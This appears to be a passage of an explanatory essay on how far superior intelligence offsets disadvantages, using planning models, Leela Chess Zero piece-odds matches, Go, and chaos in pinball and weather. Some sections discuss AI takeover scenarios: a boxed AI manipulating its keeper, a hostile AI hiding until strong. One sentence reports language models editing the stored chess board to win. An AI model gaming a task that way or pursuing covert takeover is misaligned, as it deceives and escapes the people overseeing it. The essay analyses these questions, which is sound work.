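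Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, thinks Shin deliberately gave up a few points in that game to keep the position simple. Morse adds that the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo more aggressive when it gives a head start. Shin told The Korea Times, for *Humans strike back* (2026), that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone head start. The match is still a good example of how a weaker player can protect a lead by reducing the number of ways the game could go.

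### A model in which both sides are right

The following model is this reference's own illustration. One planner examines 100 options and another examines 10,000. Each option has a value drawn at random from the same distribution, and each planner takes the best one on her list. How much better the longer list turns out to be depends on the distribution:

| Distribution of values | Average best of 100 | Average best of 10,000 |
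|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 and minimum 1 | 18 | 177 |

With uniform values, every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of n options averages n/(n + 1), which can't exceed 1, so going from 100 to 10,000 options adds about 1%. Similarly, a driver who has found a parking space almost outside a cinema gains little by looking for a closer one.

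If the options' values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, large values are possible but quickly become rare. The best of n options is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n on average. Making the list ten times longer adds about 2.3 to this average, so the best option on the longer list is worth not quite twice as much as the best on the shorter one.

In the Pareto case, the chance that an option is worth more than x is 1/x², so one option in 100 is worth more than 10, and one in 10,000 more than 100. The best of n options is worth about √(πn) on average, so having a hundred times as many options makes the best one about ten times as valuable. Someone searching through boxes at jumble sales faces this kind of distribution if most items are worth a pound or two and a very few are worth thousands.

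The gap between strong and weak planners depends on how rare the best options are and how much better they are than the rest. The number of options can't explain why the gap varies across the table, because the planners have the same lists in every row. Sanders is right if real problems resemble the parking space, and Yudkowsky is right if they resemble the jumble sale.

The model also explains how AlphaZero could win so reliably with familiar moves. If the two planners draw their lists independently, the longer list contains the best of all 10,100 options with probability 10,000/10,100, or about 99%, for every distribution in the table. When having the better plan is enough to win, the planner with more options nearly always wins, even if her plan is only slightly better.

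A head start changes this in the uniform case. If the planner with 100 options gets a bonus of 0.02, she comes out ahead about 87% of the time, because the other planner has almost no room to improve. In the Pareto case, even a bonus of 10, five times the value of an average option, would leave her ahead less than 2% of the time. Near-certain victory from an equal position is therefore poor evidence that a planner could win from a weak one. Sanders makes a similar point about chess, estimating that a grandmaster should reliably beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero starts without its queen.

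### Choosing badly from a long list

So far the planners have known exactly what each option is worth. Real planners have to guess, and a longer list of options contains more bad ones that look good.

Suppose the values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A planner who judges perfectly gets 2.51 on average from 100 options and 3.85 from 10,000. If each estimate instead has a random error with the same variance as the values, the estimates are more spread out than the true values by a factor of √2, so the best-looking of the 10,000 options appears to be worth about 5.45. Its true value is on average only half that, 2.72, because values and errors contribute equally to the estimates. The planner therefore gets 1/√2, or about 71%, of what she would get with perfect judgement.

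The result for 100 options falls in the same proportion, to 1.77, so the advantage of the longer list shrinks from 1.34 to 0.95. If the errors had 1.4 times the variance of the values, a planner with 10,000 options would do slightly worse than one who had 100 but judged them perfectly.

Good judgement can therefore be more useful than a long list of options, and games provide some evidence of this. AlphaZero looked at about 80,000 chess positions a second and its opponent, the leading program Stockfish, looked at 70 million, yet AlphaZero won 28 games of their 100-game match and lost none. Silver and colleagues attribute this to AlphaZero's neural network, which concentrated the search on the most promising moves. Morse similarly thinks that in the July match Shin was at least as good as KataGo at working out sequences of moves, but KataGo was much better at judging which of the resulting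 positions was best.

Testing can make up for poor judgement. If the planner with 10,000 options tests the ten that look best to find their true value, her average result rises from 2.72 to about 3.5, which recovers most of what she lost through her errors. AlphaZero could test ideas very easily, because a lost training game used only a little computing time and the rules always gave the correct result.

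Neither a family choosing where to live nor a general planning a battle can try ten options and compare the results. Each test takes money or time, and in a conflict it may also warn the opponent. So they have to rely on their first estimates, and for every good plan a longer list adds, it also adds some that only look good. In chaotic situations, even the most skilled planner can't remove all the error from these estimates.

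Misjudgement does more harm if the planner's errors are occasionally enormous and the true values never are. The option that looks best on a very long list is then usually the one the planner has overestimated most. For example, someone who reads ten thousand adverts for miracle diets and believes the most impressive one will probably not lose more weight than someone who reads a hundred. But if the true values follow a Pareto law and the errors are modest, the best options stand out so clearly that errors hardly matter.

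### How to tell which distribution a domain has

Where options are easy to test, people can measure how much a longer list of them helps. Suppose a charity sends out 1,000 versions of a letter asking for donations, each to a similar group of people, and records what every version brings in. As long as it includes the letters that failed, it can compare the average best result from random sets of 10 versions and of 100 with the best of all 1,000. If the gains soon disappear, the values have a ceiling. If each tenfold increase in versions adds about the same amount to the best result, the values are close to exponential. If each tenfold increase multiplies the best result by about three, they are close to the Pareto law in the table.

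Even a careful record can miss rare options. If one option in 10,000 is far better than the rest, someone who tries 100 at random has a 99% chance of never seeing it. Her results would then look like those from a domain where no such option exists. This helps Yudkowsky's case, although it doesn't show that real domains contain such options.

A better test is to bring in a much stronger planner, start both sides from equal positions, and then gradually increase the weaker side's head start. The head start that makes the contest even measures the gap. Shin's match was such a test, though three games are too few for a precise answer. Morse guesses that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. If he is right, even a perfect player could not give Shin a very large head start and still win, although Go has far more possible games than chess.

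Nobody has run such tests for wars or lawsuits, and the answer might vary within a domain. For example, a factory can't make a paperclip for less than the price of the wire, so after the first hundred cost-cutting ideas, the next ten thousand will probably save very little. But its owner might still do much better by selling the site to a supermarket.

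## How much chess skill makes up for missing pieces

A strong chess player can even up a game against a weaker one by giving piece odds, which means starting without some of her own pieces. A mother might play her son without her queen, so that he has a real chance and she doesn't have to play badly on purpose. Everything else stays the same, so the results show how much material a given amount of skill can replace.

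### Elo ratings and the value of a piece

A casual chess player may have an Elo rating of about 1,100, and a grandmaster usually has at least 2,500. If a player is rated R and her opponent S, her expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. Equal ratings give an expected score of 1/2. A player rated 400 points below her opponent can expect 1/11, or about 9%.

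In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates his own Elo rating at about 1,100 and gives 3,549 for the chess engine Stockfish 14. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,449 points means he should expect to score about one point in 1.3 million games (10^(2449/400) ≈ 1.3 million). He thinks his real chances are even worse. The formula is crude for gaps this large because nobody plays enough games to check it.

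Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The Elo value of missing pieces is the rating gap at which the stronger player, playing without them, scores 50%. If a player without a knight scores 50% against people rated 600 points below her, the knight is worth 600 Elo points at that level.

### When the extra pieces won

In April 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the engine Komodo, which started each one without a knight. Both sides had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon puts the rating gap at 900 points, which in normal chess would give Komodo a score of about 99.5 out of 100. In a survey before the match, about three-quarters of respondents predicted a resounding win for the engine.

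Smerdon blundered away his extra piece in the first game and lost, then won the other five. He swapped pieces whenever he could, sometimes giving up a pawn to do it, and blocked the centre with his own pawns to limit Komodo's tactical chances. He suspects that people had predicted the result from either the rating gap or the missing knight, without weighing one against the other.

The Elo formula predicts a score of five out of six for a player rated 280 points above his opponent. The knight therefore made up for the 900-point gap and added another 280, so it was worth nearly 1,200 points. Six games give only a rough figure, but it is close to an estimate by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo. Kaufman, as quoted by titotal, says a knight is worth around 1,000 points when the weaker player is roughly an international master, the title below grandmaster.

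Kaufman adds that an extra knight is worth much less among weaker players. Between himself and his students it was worth about 600 rating points, and among average eight-year-olds he would put it at perhaps 50. A child who loses a piece every few moves will soon lose the extra knight too, so the advantage depends on having enough skill to keep it.

In titotal's experiment, the amateur played ten games against Stockfish without its queen and lost only one. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, he won about half of the few games they played. Like Smerdon, he exchanged pieces at every opportunity. When Stockfish had no queen, he began with 39 points of material against its 30, or 30% more. If both sides then lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 points against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

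Rook odds were much harder for him. He needed about 20 games to draw and another 30 to win. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so he faced Stockfish on almost equal terms in the opening. By the time his extra rook could help, he had generally lost most of his lead. An army with a large reserve on the far side of a mountain range has a similar problem.

If the formula applies, an amateur who scores 90% against Stockfish is performing at about 3,900, which makes the queen worth some 2,800 points to him. Ted Sanders's estimate of the queen's value to AlphaZero is lower. In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* he rates AlphaZero at about 3,500 and a pawn at 200 points. He counts the queen as ten pawns, so AlphaZero should play at about 1,500 without it, or 1,700 if the queen is counted as the usual nine. He therefore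 expects a grandmaster to win, and concludes that even superintelligence can't overcome a missing queen.

The value of a queen depended heavily on how the engine chose its moves, though both writers had treated it as a fact about chess.

### Playing against an opponent who makes mistakes

Stockfish searches for the move that would be best against a perfect opponent. Without a queen, it would lose to a perfect opponent whatever it played, so its search does little to favour the moves that give a human the most chances to go wrong. It may even allow exchanges that make the game easier for the human. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that when one side starts with fewer pieces, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the side with fewer pieces often has to give up more pawns to do so.

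The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's methods, began working on this in late 2023. They started with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine evaluate positions as though its opponent were weaker. The early results were roughly what Sanders would have expected. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, Leela without its queen played rapid games at a Lichess level of about 1,800 in early 2024. Lichess ratings run higher than official ones at that level, and titotal's 1,600 there, for example, corresponded to an official rating of about 1,100.

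Leela's neural network had also learned from games in which both sides started with all their pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) says that when a bishop was missing, the network misjudged the pawn structure as if the bishop were still there. So the developers trained new networks for odds games. In each training game, a version of Leela with a piece missing played against a network trained on records of human games to imitate human players. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, says each new network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games. The two sides never swapped colours, so the new network learned how to play one colour with a piece missing and how people play the other.

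The next improvement, introduced in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), changed how the engine searches the opponent's replies. To evaluate a possible move, an engine like Leela normally tries the replies many times, and tries those that turn out best for the opponent more and more often. The new method stops this shift after a set number of tries, N. If the engine has tried a reply n times by that point, the search after that has the opponent choose it with probability n/N, even if deeper search shows the reply to be a mistake. The engine searches its own moves as before.

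Suppose the chess engine Leela is a queen down and considering a trap. The opponent's natural-looking reply would lose a rook and give Leela a 60% chance of winning, while a reply that is hard to see would leave Leela with 2%. Leela's search examines the natural reply eight times in its first ten looks and the other reply twice. An ordinary search would then find that the second reply is better, examine almost nothing else, and value the trap at about 2%. If the search instead keeps the 80/20 split, it values the trap at 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 48%, so Leela will set the trap, and most people will fall into it.

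Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent and counted how often Leela won:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, Leela did worse when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800, so the developers had been limiting how far their queen-odds version searched. The longer Leela calculated, the better it got at finding replies that defeated its own traps, and the more it played like an engine in a normal game. The search wrongly assumed that the opponent would find those replies too. Once that assumption changed, extra calculation became very useful.

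The table comes from games against one program, so the gain could differ against people. Joshi reports that the new search added about 150 Elo points against humans online. That is close to the gain in the middle row, which is 160 points if we treat the percentages as expected scores.

With no new rule or extra piece, Leela began to choose legal moves that engines had rejected because a perfect opponent would refute them. These are a kind of overlooked move, although no single one wins the game. They also show that engines still had much to learn about beating people from a lost position.

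People disagree about how much Leela's odds versions depend on human weakness. A TalkChess forum user suggested that they play the trickiest move instead of the strongest, which probably works less well against other engines. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, replies that avoiding even exchanges is right against any opponent, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. In his team's tests, the odds versions did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. He expects a smaller advantage against traditional engines.

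### Results from 2024 to 2026

Each row of this table gives Leela's points first:

| Date | Opponent | Leela's missing piece | Time limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| By November 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | Rapid | 15–3 |
| By January 2025 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | Classical | 3.5–4.5 |
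| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Players in Jerusalem | Rook | Classical | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | Blitz | 14–20 |

In blitz, each player typically has three to five minutes for the whole game, plus a second or two per move. Rapid games allow perhaps 15 minutes, and classical games an hour or more.

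Navara, Liang and Benjamin are all grandmasters. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that Leela lost to Navara with its ordinary network and beat Liang with one made for odds games. If Navara and Liang are about equally strong, the new network added about 280 Elo points, though the mix of rapid and blitz games may have differed. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two against Lenderman in an unofficial match on Lichess. The engine Komodo Dragon had won only three of its 21 knight-odds games against grandmasters in official matches at the same speed.

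Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, played his matches after the change to the search. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, notes that Nakamura did well compared with his peers. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Nakamura lost again at rook odds, although he also had the first move in eight of the 14 games.

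The classical test at rook odds took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 players at a chess club in Jerusalem played Leela over the internet. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to try hard. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 rook-odds games running at once. It won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew eight and lost five.

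Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. Under the Elo formula, 71% corresponds to a rating lead of 155 points. The opponents' average rating was 2,166, so Leela performed at 2,321 without a rook. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise.

Everyone who beat Leela had a Lichess accuracy score of at least 97%. The score measures how closely a player's moves match an engine's evaluation. Some players lost with scores above 90%. This pattern is partly due to how accuracy is measured, since someone who starts far ahead and stays far ahead can't have made many bad mistakes. Still, it suggests that an extra rook is not enough for a strong club player who makes a few errors.

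Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. After 300 games, Leela was scoring over 86% against the strongest challengers, so he gave players an extra second per move. They played more than 400 games at the slower speed before anyone won the prize.

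The winner was Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700. He finished with 20 points to Leela's 14, despite a losing record on his first day. Felix Xie, an international master, came second with 25 points to Leela's 32, and nobody else was close. Xiong said it had helped to practise beforehand with very fast games against Leela at full queen odds.

On 21 March 2026 the developers opened another blitz challenge, in which Leela started without its two knights. Kaufman thought this should be a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight, and expected that winning would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

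Kaufman has revised his piece values because of these results. He now values a knight at about 3 pawns in the starting position, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. The traditional values are more accurate in the endgame, when a rook has open lines to use. The rook's lower value at the start is consistent with titotal's trouble at rook odds.

In late 2024, Leela's developers estimated that each additional point of missing material lowered its strength by about 70 Elo points, whereas Sanders had assumed 200 per pawn. The developers' estimate comes from comparing one handicap with another, so it may not hold for the first piece removed.

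Sanders's estimate of playing strength at queen odds now looks too low, but his conclusion has held up better. Leela's developers said that by December 2025 a human needed to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even with it at queen odds in blitz. That is a rating of about 2,400, 900 points above his estimate. But Sanders wasn't thinking of games that last only a few minutes. If slower play lowers Leela's rating as much at queen odds as it did at rook odds, Leela would play at about 1,800 in classical games without its queen, and a grandmaster would still beat it easily.

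An amateur rated 1,100 would not beat a far superior opponent that tries to exploit mistakes, even with an extra queen. When titotal wrote that he could beat a far superior opponent with that advantage, he had shown this only against an engine that wasn't trying to exploit his mistakes.

### Time to think and the number of moves

Against top-50 grandmasters in blitz, Leela without a rook won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2,909. Its rating in the classical games in Jerusalem was 2,321. The developers attribute the difference mainly to people having more time to think, and note that the gap between human blitz and classical play is usually estimated at about 500 points.

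The two groups of opponents were very different, though, and Leela tends to perform better against stronger players. It often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly, and weaker players are more likely to take it. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela had a performance rating of 2,417, which reduces the difference to about 490 points. The effect of time is evidently large, but these games don't isolate it from the effect of stronger opponents.

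A simple model shows why time matters so much. Suppose a player with an extra piece has a 1% chance of making a decisive mistake on each move. Her chance of avoiding one for 70 moves is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. If more time halves her rate of mistakes, that chance rises to about 70%. If she instead trades enough pieces to finish the game in 30 moves, it rises to about 74%. Leela avoids exchanges and blocks the position, and in the queen-for-knight challenge people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it.

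In real games, unlike in the model, many losses come from several small errors. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, says people lose partly because Leela outplays them and partly because they blunder. He adds that at full queen odds, Leela usually wins only if the human makes a fairly obvious blunder. In every case the human starts with a winning position, so Leela can't win unless the human makes a mistake.

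Benjamin's classical match shows how a person can keep mistakes rare. Benjamin, who was 60 and rated 2,473, won the first two games by steering them into closed positions with symmetrical pawns. Later he protected his lead by taking draws, even in positions where he was ahead. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explained before the match that even strong players now needed long games to remain competitive at knight odds. After Jerusalem, the developers estimated that a player rated about 2,400 would be an even match for Leela in classical games at rook odds, and one rated about 2,600 at knight odds.

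### Biases in the online games

By December 2025, Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games on Lichess. These games provide far more data than the matches, but Leela's opponents chose the handicaps and could stop whenever they liked.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post with graphs of these games, suggests several reasons why the record overstates Leela's strength. People who start to win regularly tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and continue. Many also copy Leela's speed, although they have time to think. A reader added that the games don't affect anyone's rating and Leela always accepts a rematch, so people resign positions they would normally play on. The post includes a guess that such effects raise Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

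One spike in the graphs came from a single person who had played more than a thousand games. Someone like that also gets used to Leela's tricks, which makes Leela's results look worse. Secret help from an engine would also make them look worse. Kaufman considers such cheating a bigger risk in slow games with prizes, where it is harder to detect, and this is one reason his challenges use blitz.

The prize matches avoid some of these problems because the players were identified and had a reason to try hard. The early experiment by titotal involved only one amateur, and he stopped playing at rook odds soon after he finally won, so his success rate of about 2% is very uncertain.

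### What changes outside chess

Skill can't make up for every shortage of pieces in chess. A lone king can't give checkmate, so even a perfect player can't win with one, and will lose to a beginner who knows the basic checkmates. In titotal's view, there is always some imbalance that no intelligence can overcome. The rules of chess guarantee such a limit. A limit is also very plausible in real conflicts when the imbalance is extreme, but nobody can calculate where it lies.

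A large advantage well short of that limit can be enough for someone with hardly any experience to win. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life. He beat Leela when it was missing both bishops and both knights, on about his tenth attempt, by defending his pieces and trading them off.

A real conflict may be far more unequal than a chess game in which one side is missing a queen, and this would favour the side with more resources. An extra queen gives a player 30% more material. titotal imagines a rogue AI that people discover early, when it faces the world's armies and still depends on humans for electricity and computers. But he accepts that outnumbered generals have often won, so having 30% more people would be worth less than an extra queen.

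Recruitment mostly helps the weaker side, if that side is persuasive. A chess player who is a rook down can't recruit the opponent's pieces, and can gain new ones only by moving a pawn to the far end of the board. A small company that is losing to a large one can hire away its best engineer or find an investor. But the large company can recruit too, and it can usually pay more.

Deceit can help the more intelligent side more in a real conflict than in chess, where both players know from the first move that they are opponents. One of titotal's readers objected that a hostile AI would not announce itself while it was weak, so people might not discover the contest until they had lost their advantage. But hidden information can also hurt the more intelligent side. Leela always knows where every enemy piece is, whereas a burglar may not know that the owner has come home early.

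Invention favours the side that is better at research, provided it has the time and equipment. A country that is losing a war may develop a better radar, whereas a chess player cannot change how a bishop moves. But the enemy may have more laboratories, and the radar may arrive too late. An AI could also look for ways to win outside the rules, as some language models did when they edited the file that stored the chess board.

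The side with an advantage would also find a real conflict harder to simplify than a chess game. Smerdon could force exchanges until Komodo had almost nothing left to work with. A shopkeeper can similarly limit a thief's options by locking the side door and keeping less cash in the till, but she can't remove the customers, the deliveries or the street outside. The remaining complications favour the planner who handles them better.

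Trial and error is much easier in chess than in a real conflict, which helps the defender in the real conflict. Leela's developers could generate hundreds of thousands of games against imitation humans. A planner can study records of how people behave, and may predict many of their mistakes, but it can't rehearse a company takeover against the real directors 100,000 times.

The effect of time depends on who controls the pace. In chess, the rules make a fast engine wait for its opponent to move, and people do much better when they have more time per move. Outside chess, a fast planner could act several times before a committee had even met. But if the planner needs a permit, a delivery or a new factory before it can continue, the committee has time to think.

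## How unpredictability limits long-range plans

A chess engine can work out exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves, but nobody can do that for a long chain of real events. Some writers argue that this would limit even a superintelligence. They ask how much headroom there is between the best human performance at a task and the best possible. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two ways for headroom to be small. People may already do the task almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or the task may be so hard that no intelligence could do it well.

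Their examples of impossibly hard tasks come from chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. The best known is the weather. Computer simulations forecast the next few days well and have improved steadily, but more than about ten days ahead they do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) dismisses as ridiculous a story people sometimes tell, in which an AI in a sealed box takes control of the world by making one remark to its keeper. In the story, the remark slightly changes her tone with the next person she meets, which starts a chain of events that ends with the AI in control. The paper's objection is that the plan would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain.

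### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly a forecast can fail. He simplifies the pinball table to the three round disks near the top, each of radius R, with a gap of at least L between any two. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball never loses speed. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible. A real machine is messier, so if this simplified game is unpredictable, real pinball is too.

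Suppose the ball is heading for a disk along a line that misses the disk's centre by a distance b. It strikes the edge at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. Now imagine another ball on a parallel path a tiny distance db away. It strikes at a slightly different angle, and the difference dθ satisfies db = R cos θ dθ. A ball leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles the difference, and the two paths separate at an angle of 2dθ. By the time the balls have travelled the distance L to the next disk, they are at least this far apart:

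2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least 2L/R, and N bounces multiply it by at least (2L/R)ᴺ.

Heninger takes L = 5 cm and R = 2 cm, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by 5. If two possible paths start 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, about the width of an atom, 12 bounces multiply that distance by 5¹² = 244,140,625, to about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it completely.

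Better measurement helps surprisingly little, as the same factor of 5 shows for other starting points:

| Uncertainty at the start | Bounces until it exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 4 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 12 |

From the top row to the bottom, the measurement becomes a million times more precise, and the forecast extends eight bounces further. Thinking harder about the same measurement does not extend the forecast, because the geometry is already simple. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might predict eight bounces better than people can if it designed sharper cameras or smoother balls.

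His argument that precision has to stop at the width of an atom is less convincing. He appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. But a pinball weighs about 80 grams, and for something that heavy the principle allows a precision roughly ten million times finer. Since 5¹⁰ is just under ten million, the extra precision would let a forecaster predict only about ten more bounces, and in practice heat and rough surfaces would ruin the forecast much sooner.

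### Steering without a long forecast

Some people are much better at pinball than others, which seems odd if the game is unpredictable. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flippers. They keep it away from the disks as much as they can. He takes this as support for his view, since the players improve by avoiding chaos rather than predicting it.

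The essayist Gwern Branwen draws the opposite conclusion. The calculation shows how long an untouched ball stays predictable, not how many points a player can score. If a skilled player can keep scoring from the ramps, the chaos around the disks doesn't limit her to a low score. Gwern is right, because the 12-bounce limit applies to predicting the path of an untouched ball, and a player can score well without doing that.

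Gwern also argues that unstable systems are often easy to steer, because a small push has a large effect. A broom balanced upright on a palm will fall if left alone, and nobody can say in which direction. But a child can keep it up for minutes by moving her hand a little whenever it starts to lean, without needing to know where the broom would be in ten seconds.

The same is true of the pinball. Suppose a machine could watch the ball and correct its path to within 0.1 millimetres after every bounce. By the next disk the error might have grown to half a millimetre, and the machine would correct it again. The ball could go on bouncing for as long as the machine worked, although a single measurement that precise can't predict even four bounces. Gwern thinks faster corrections, stronger corrections and better forecasts can partly replace one another. For example, the systems that hold hot plasma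 in place in fusion experiments aren't very clever, but they are very fast.

Unlike forecasting, steering requires fresh information and repeated chances to act. A pinball player can't reach a ball among the disks with her flippers, so she would need a magnet or some other way to move it. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather somewhat by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust what they did every day to control it.

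Gwern argues that if a butterfly's flap could cause a hurricane, another flap could prevent one. But picking the right flap a month ahead would require a forecast that chaos rules out. This is why the boxed AI's plan fails. It relies on one remark to set off a long chain of events that the AI can't then influence. Chaos is a much weaker objection to an AI that stays in contact with the people involved, sees how they respond and changes its approach.

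Another reply is that if chaos made planning impossible for a superintelligence, it would make planning impossible for people too. Yet a couple can set a wedding date a year ahead and have nearly all their guests arrive on time, even though they can't predict the weather or what anyone will say at lunch. They rely on predictable things, such as calendars, train timetables and their guests' wish not to offend them.

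Anyone arguing that a superintelligence could plan little better than people would have to show that people have already found nearly all of this regularity. That would also imply that people will make little further progress. Heninger and Johnson claim only that some tasks have low limits on performance, and think many others leave ample room for improvement.

The average behaviour of a chaotic system is often predictable when its details are not. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it can estimate its profit for the year. In some systems even the averages shift unpredictably, so estimating them wouldn't help, although a superintelligence might notice patterns that people have missed.

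The human brain may be the most important case. Chaos in networks of neurons typically becomes noticeable in less than a second, according to AI Impacts. Where a person's behaviour depends on this chaos, even a near-perfect copy of her brain would soon stop behaving as she does, so an AI couldn't find the perfect thing to say by trying a thousand sentences on the copy. But a swindler can manipulate people without such a copy, because he knows that many will hurry if they think their bank account is in danger, and he can adjust his story as he listens to them. AI Impacts thinks it plausible that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low, but says it has not yet compared this with the most effective brainwashing humans have managed.

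### A high score without the ball

Gwern's *Hacking Pinball High Scores* (2025) looks at a different goal, which is to convince somebody else that one has a high score. It lists dozens of methods, including these:

| What the cheat interferes with | Example |
|---|---|
| The player | Pay a professional to play instead |
| The ball | Steer it from outside with a magnet |
| The machine's records | Bribe the owner to add a name to the high-score table |
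| The display | Put false digits over the real ones |
| The evidence | Edit a photograph |
| The judge | Bribe or drug him |
| The meaning of "high score" | Claim the record for today, or for Nevada |

A player can also look for a machine whose highest score already belongs to someone with the same initials, or build a new machine that nobody else has played. Chaos in a system only hinders people who have to go through that system, and none of these methods requires anyone to predict a ball's path through 12 bounces.

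Most of the methods still depend on something else that is hard to predict. The owner may refuse the bribe and tell everyone about it, or the judge may ask for another game. The player could tilt the machine without setting off its alarm by playing aboard an aircraft that flies in steep arcs to produce weightlessness, but that would take far more effort than practising.

Whether it is fair to change the goal like this in the argument depends on what the planner originally wanted. Suppose a café offers a free dinner for the month's highest pinball score. A student who only wants to eat can win the dinner with an edited photograph of the score, so the photograph is a real, though dishonest, route to his goal. It does nothing for his friend, who wants to become good at pinball. Someone who wants to be admired gets part of what he wants, until people ask him to show them how he did it.

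Whether a shortcut refutes an argument also depends on what the other side claimed. A forged score would refute someone who said that chaos makes the free dinner safe from cheats, but it doesn't refute Heninger's calculation about the ball. Similarly, anyone who argues that an AI couldn't gain power because markets and weather are chaotic must also consider other ways to gain power, such as bribery and theft. Both sides should therefore state the goal before anyone looks for ways to reach it, so that nobody can later swap it for an easier one, as the uncle does when he talks his niece out of their bet.

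### Do long-term decisions reward intelligence less?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that being better at processing information helps less the further ahead one plans. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model easily beats a simple one over the next few days, but its lead shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until neither does better than the seasonal average. They expect the same of companies and countries, where many people who are hard to predict react to one another.

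If unpredictability limits long-range plans, a very capable AI would have a large advantage over people in designing a bridge or writing a program, because others can judge the result on its own merits. Its advantage would be smaller in choosing a company's ten-year strategy. Barak and Edelman doubt the value of strategies that only work if everyone follows them blindly for years, like a queen sacrifice whose purpose becomes clear thirty moves later. The gap they predict is smaller still because they compare the AI with people who have AI tools of their own.

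They also see a problem in how developers train such planners. Suppose a plan takes 100 steps, each with a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, and the system gets a reward only if it completes the plan. It will succeed in about 0.6% of attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006), so it will rarely learn anything about what works. This obstacle is specific to one way of learning, so a better training method might remove it, though no training method can remove chaos.

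One reader objected that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that gives it a decisive advantage. Showing that such strategies are usually worthless therefore does not show that the AI can't win. This is a fair objection to the confident title, although the AI would also have to recognise the good strategy among many that merely look good.

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman turn to the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. They report average scores for several occupations from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues:

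| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | about 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | about 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | about 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | about 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | about 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
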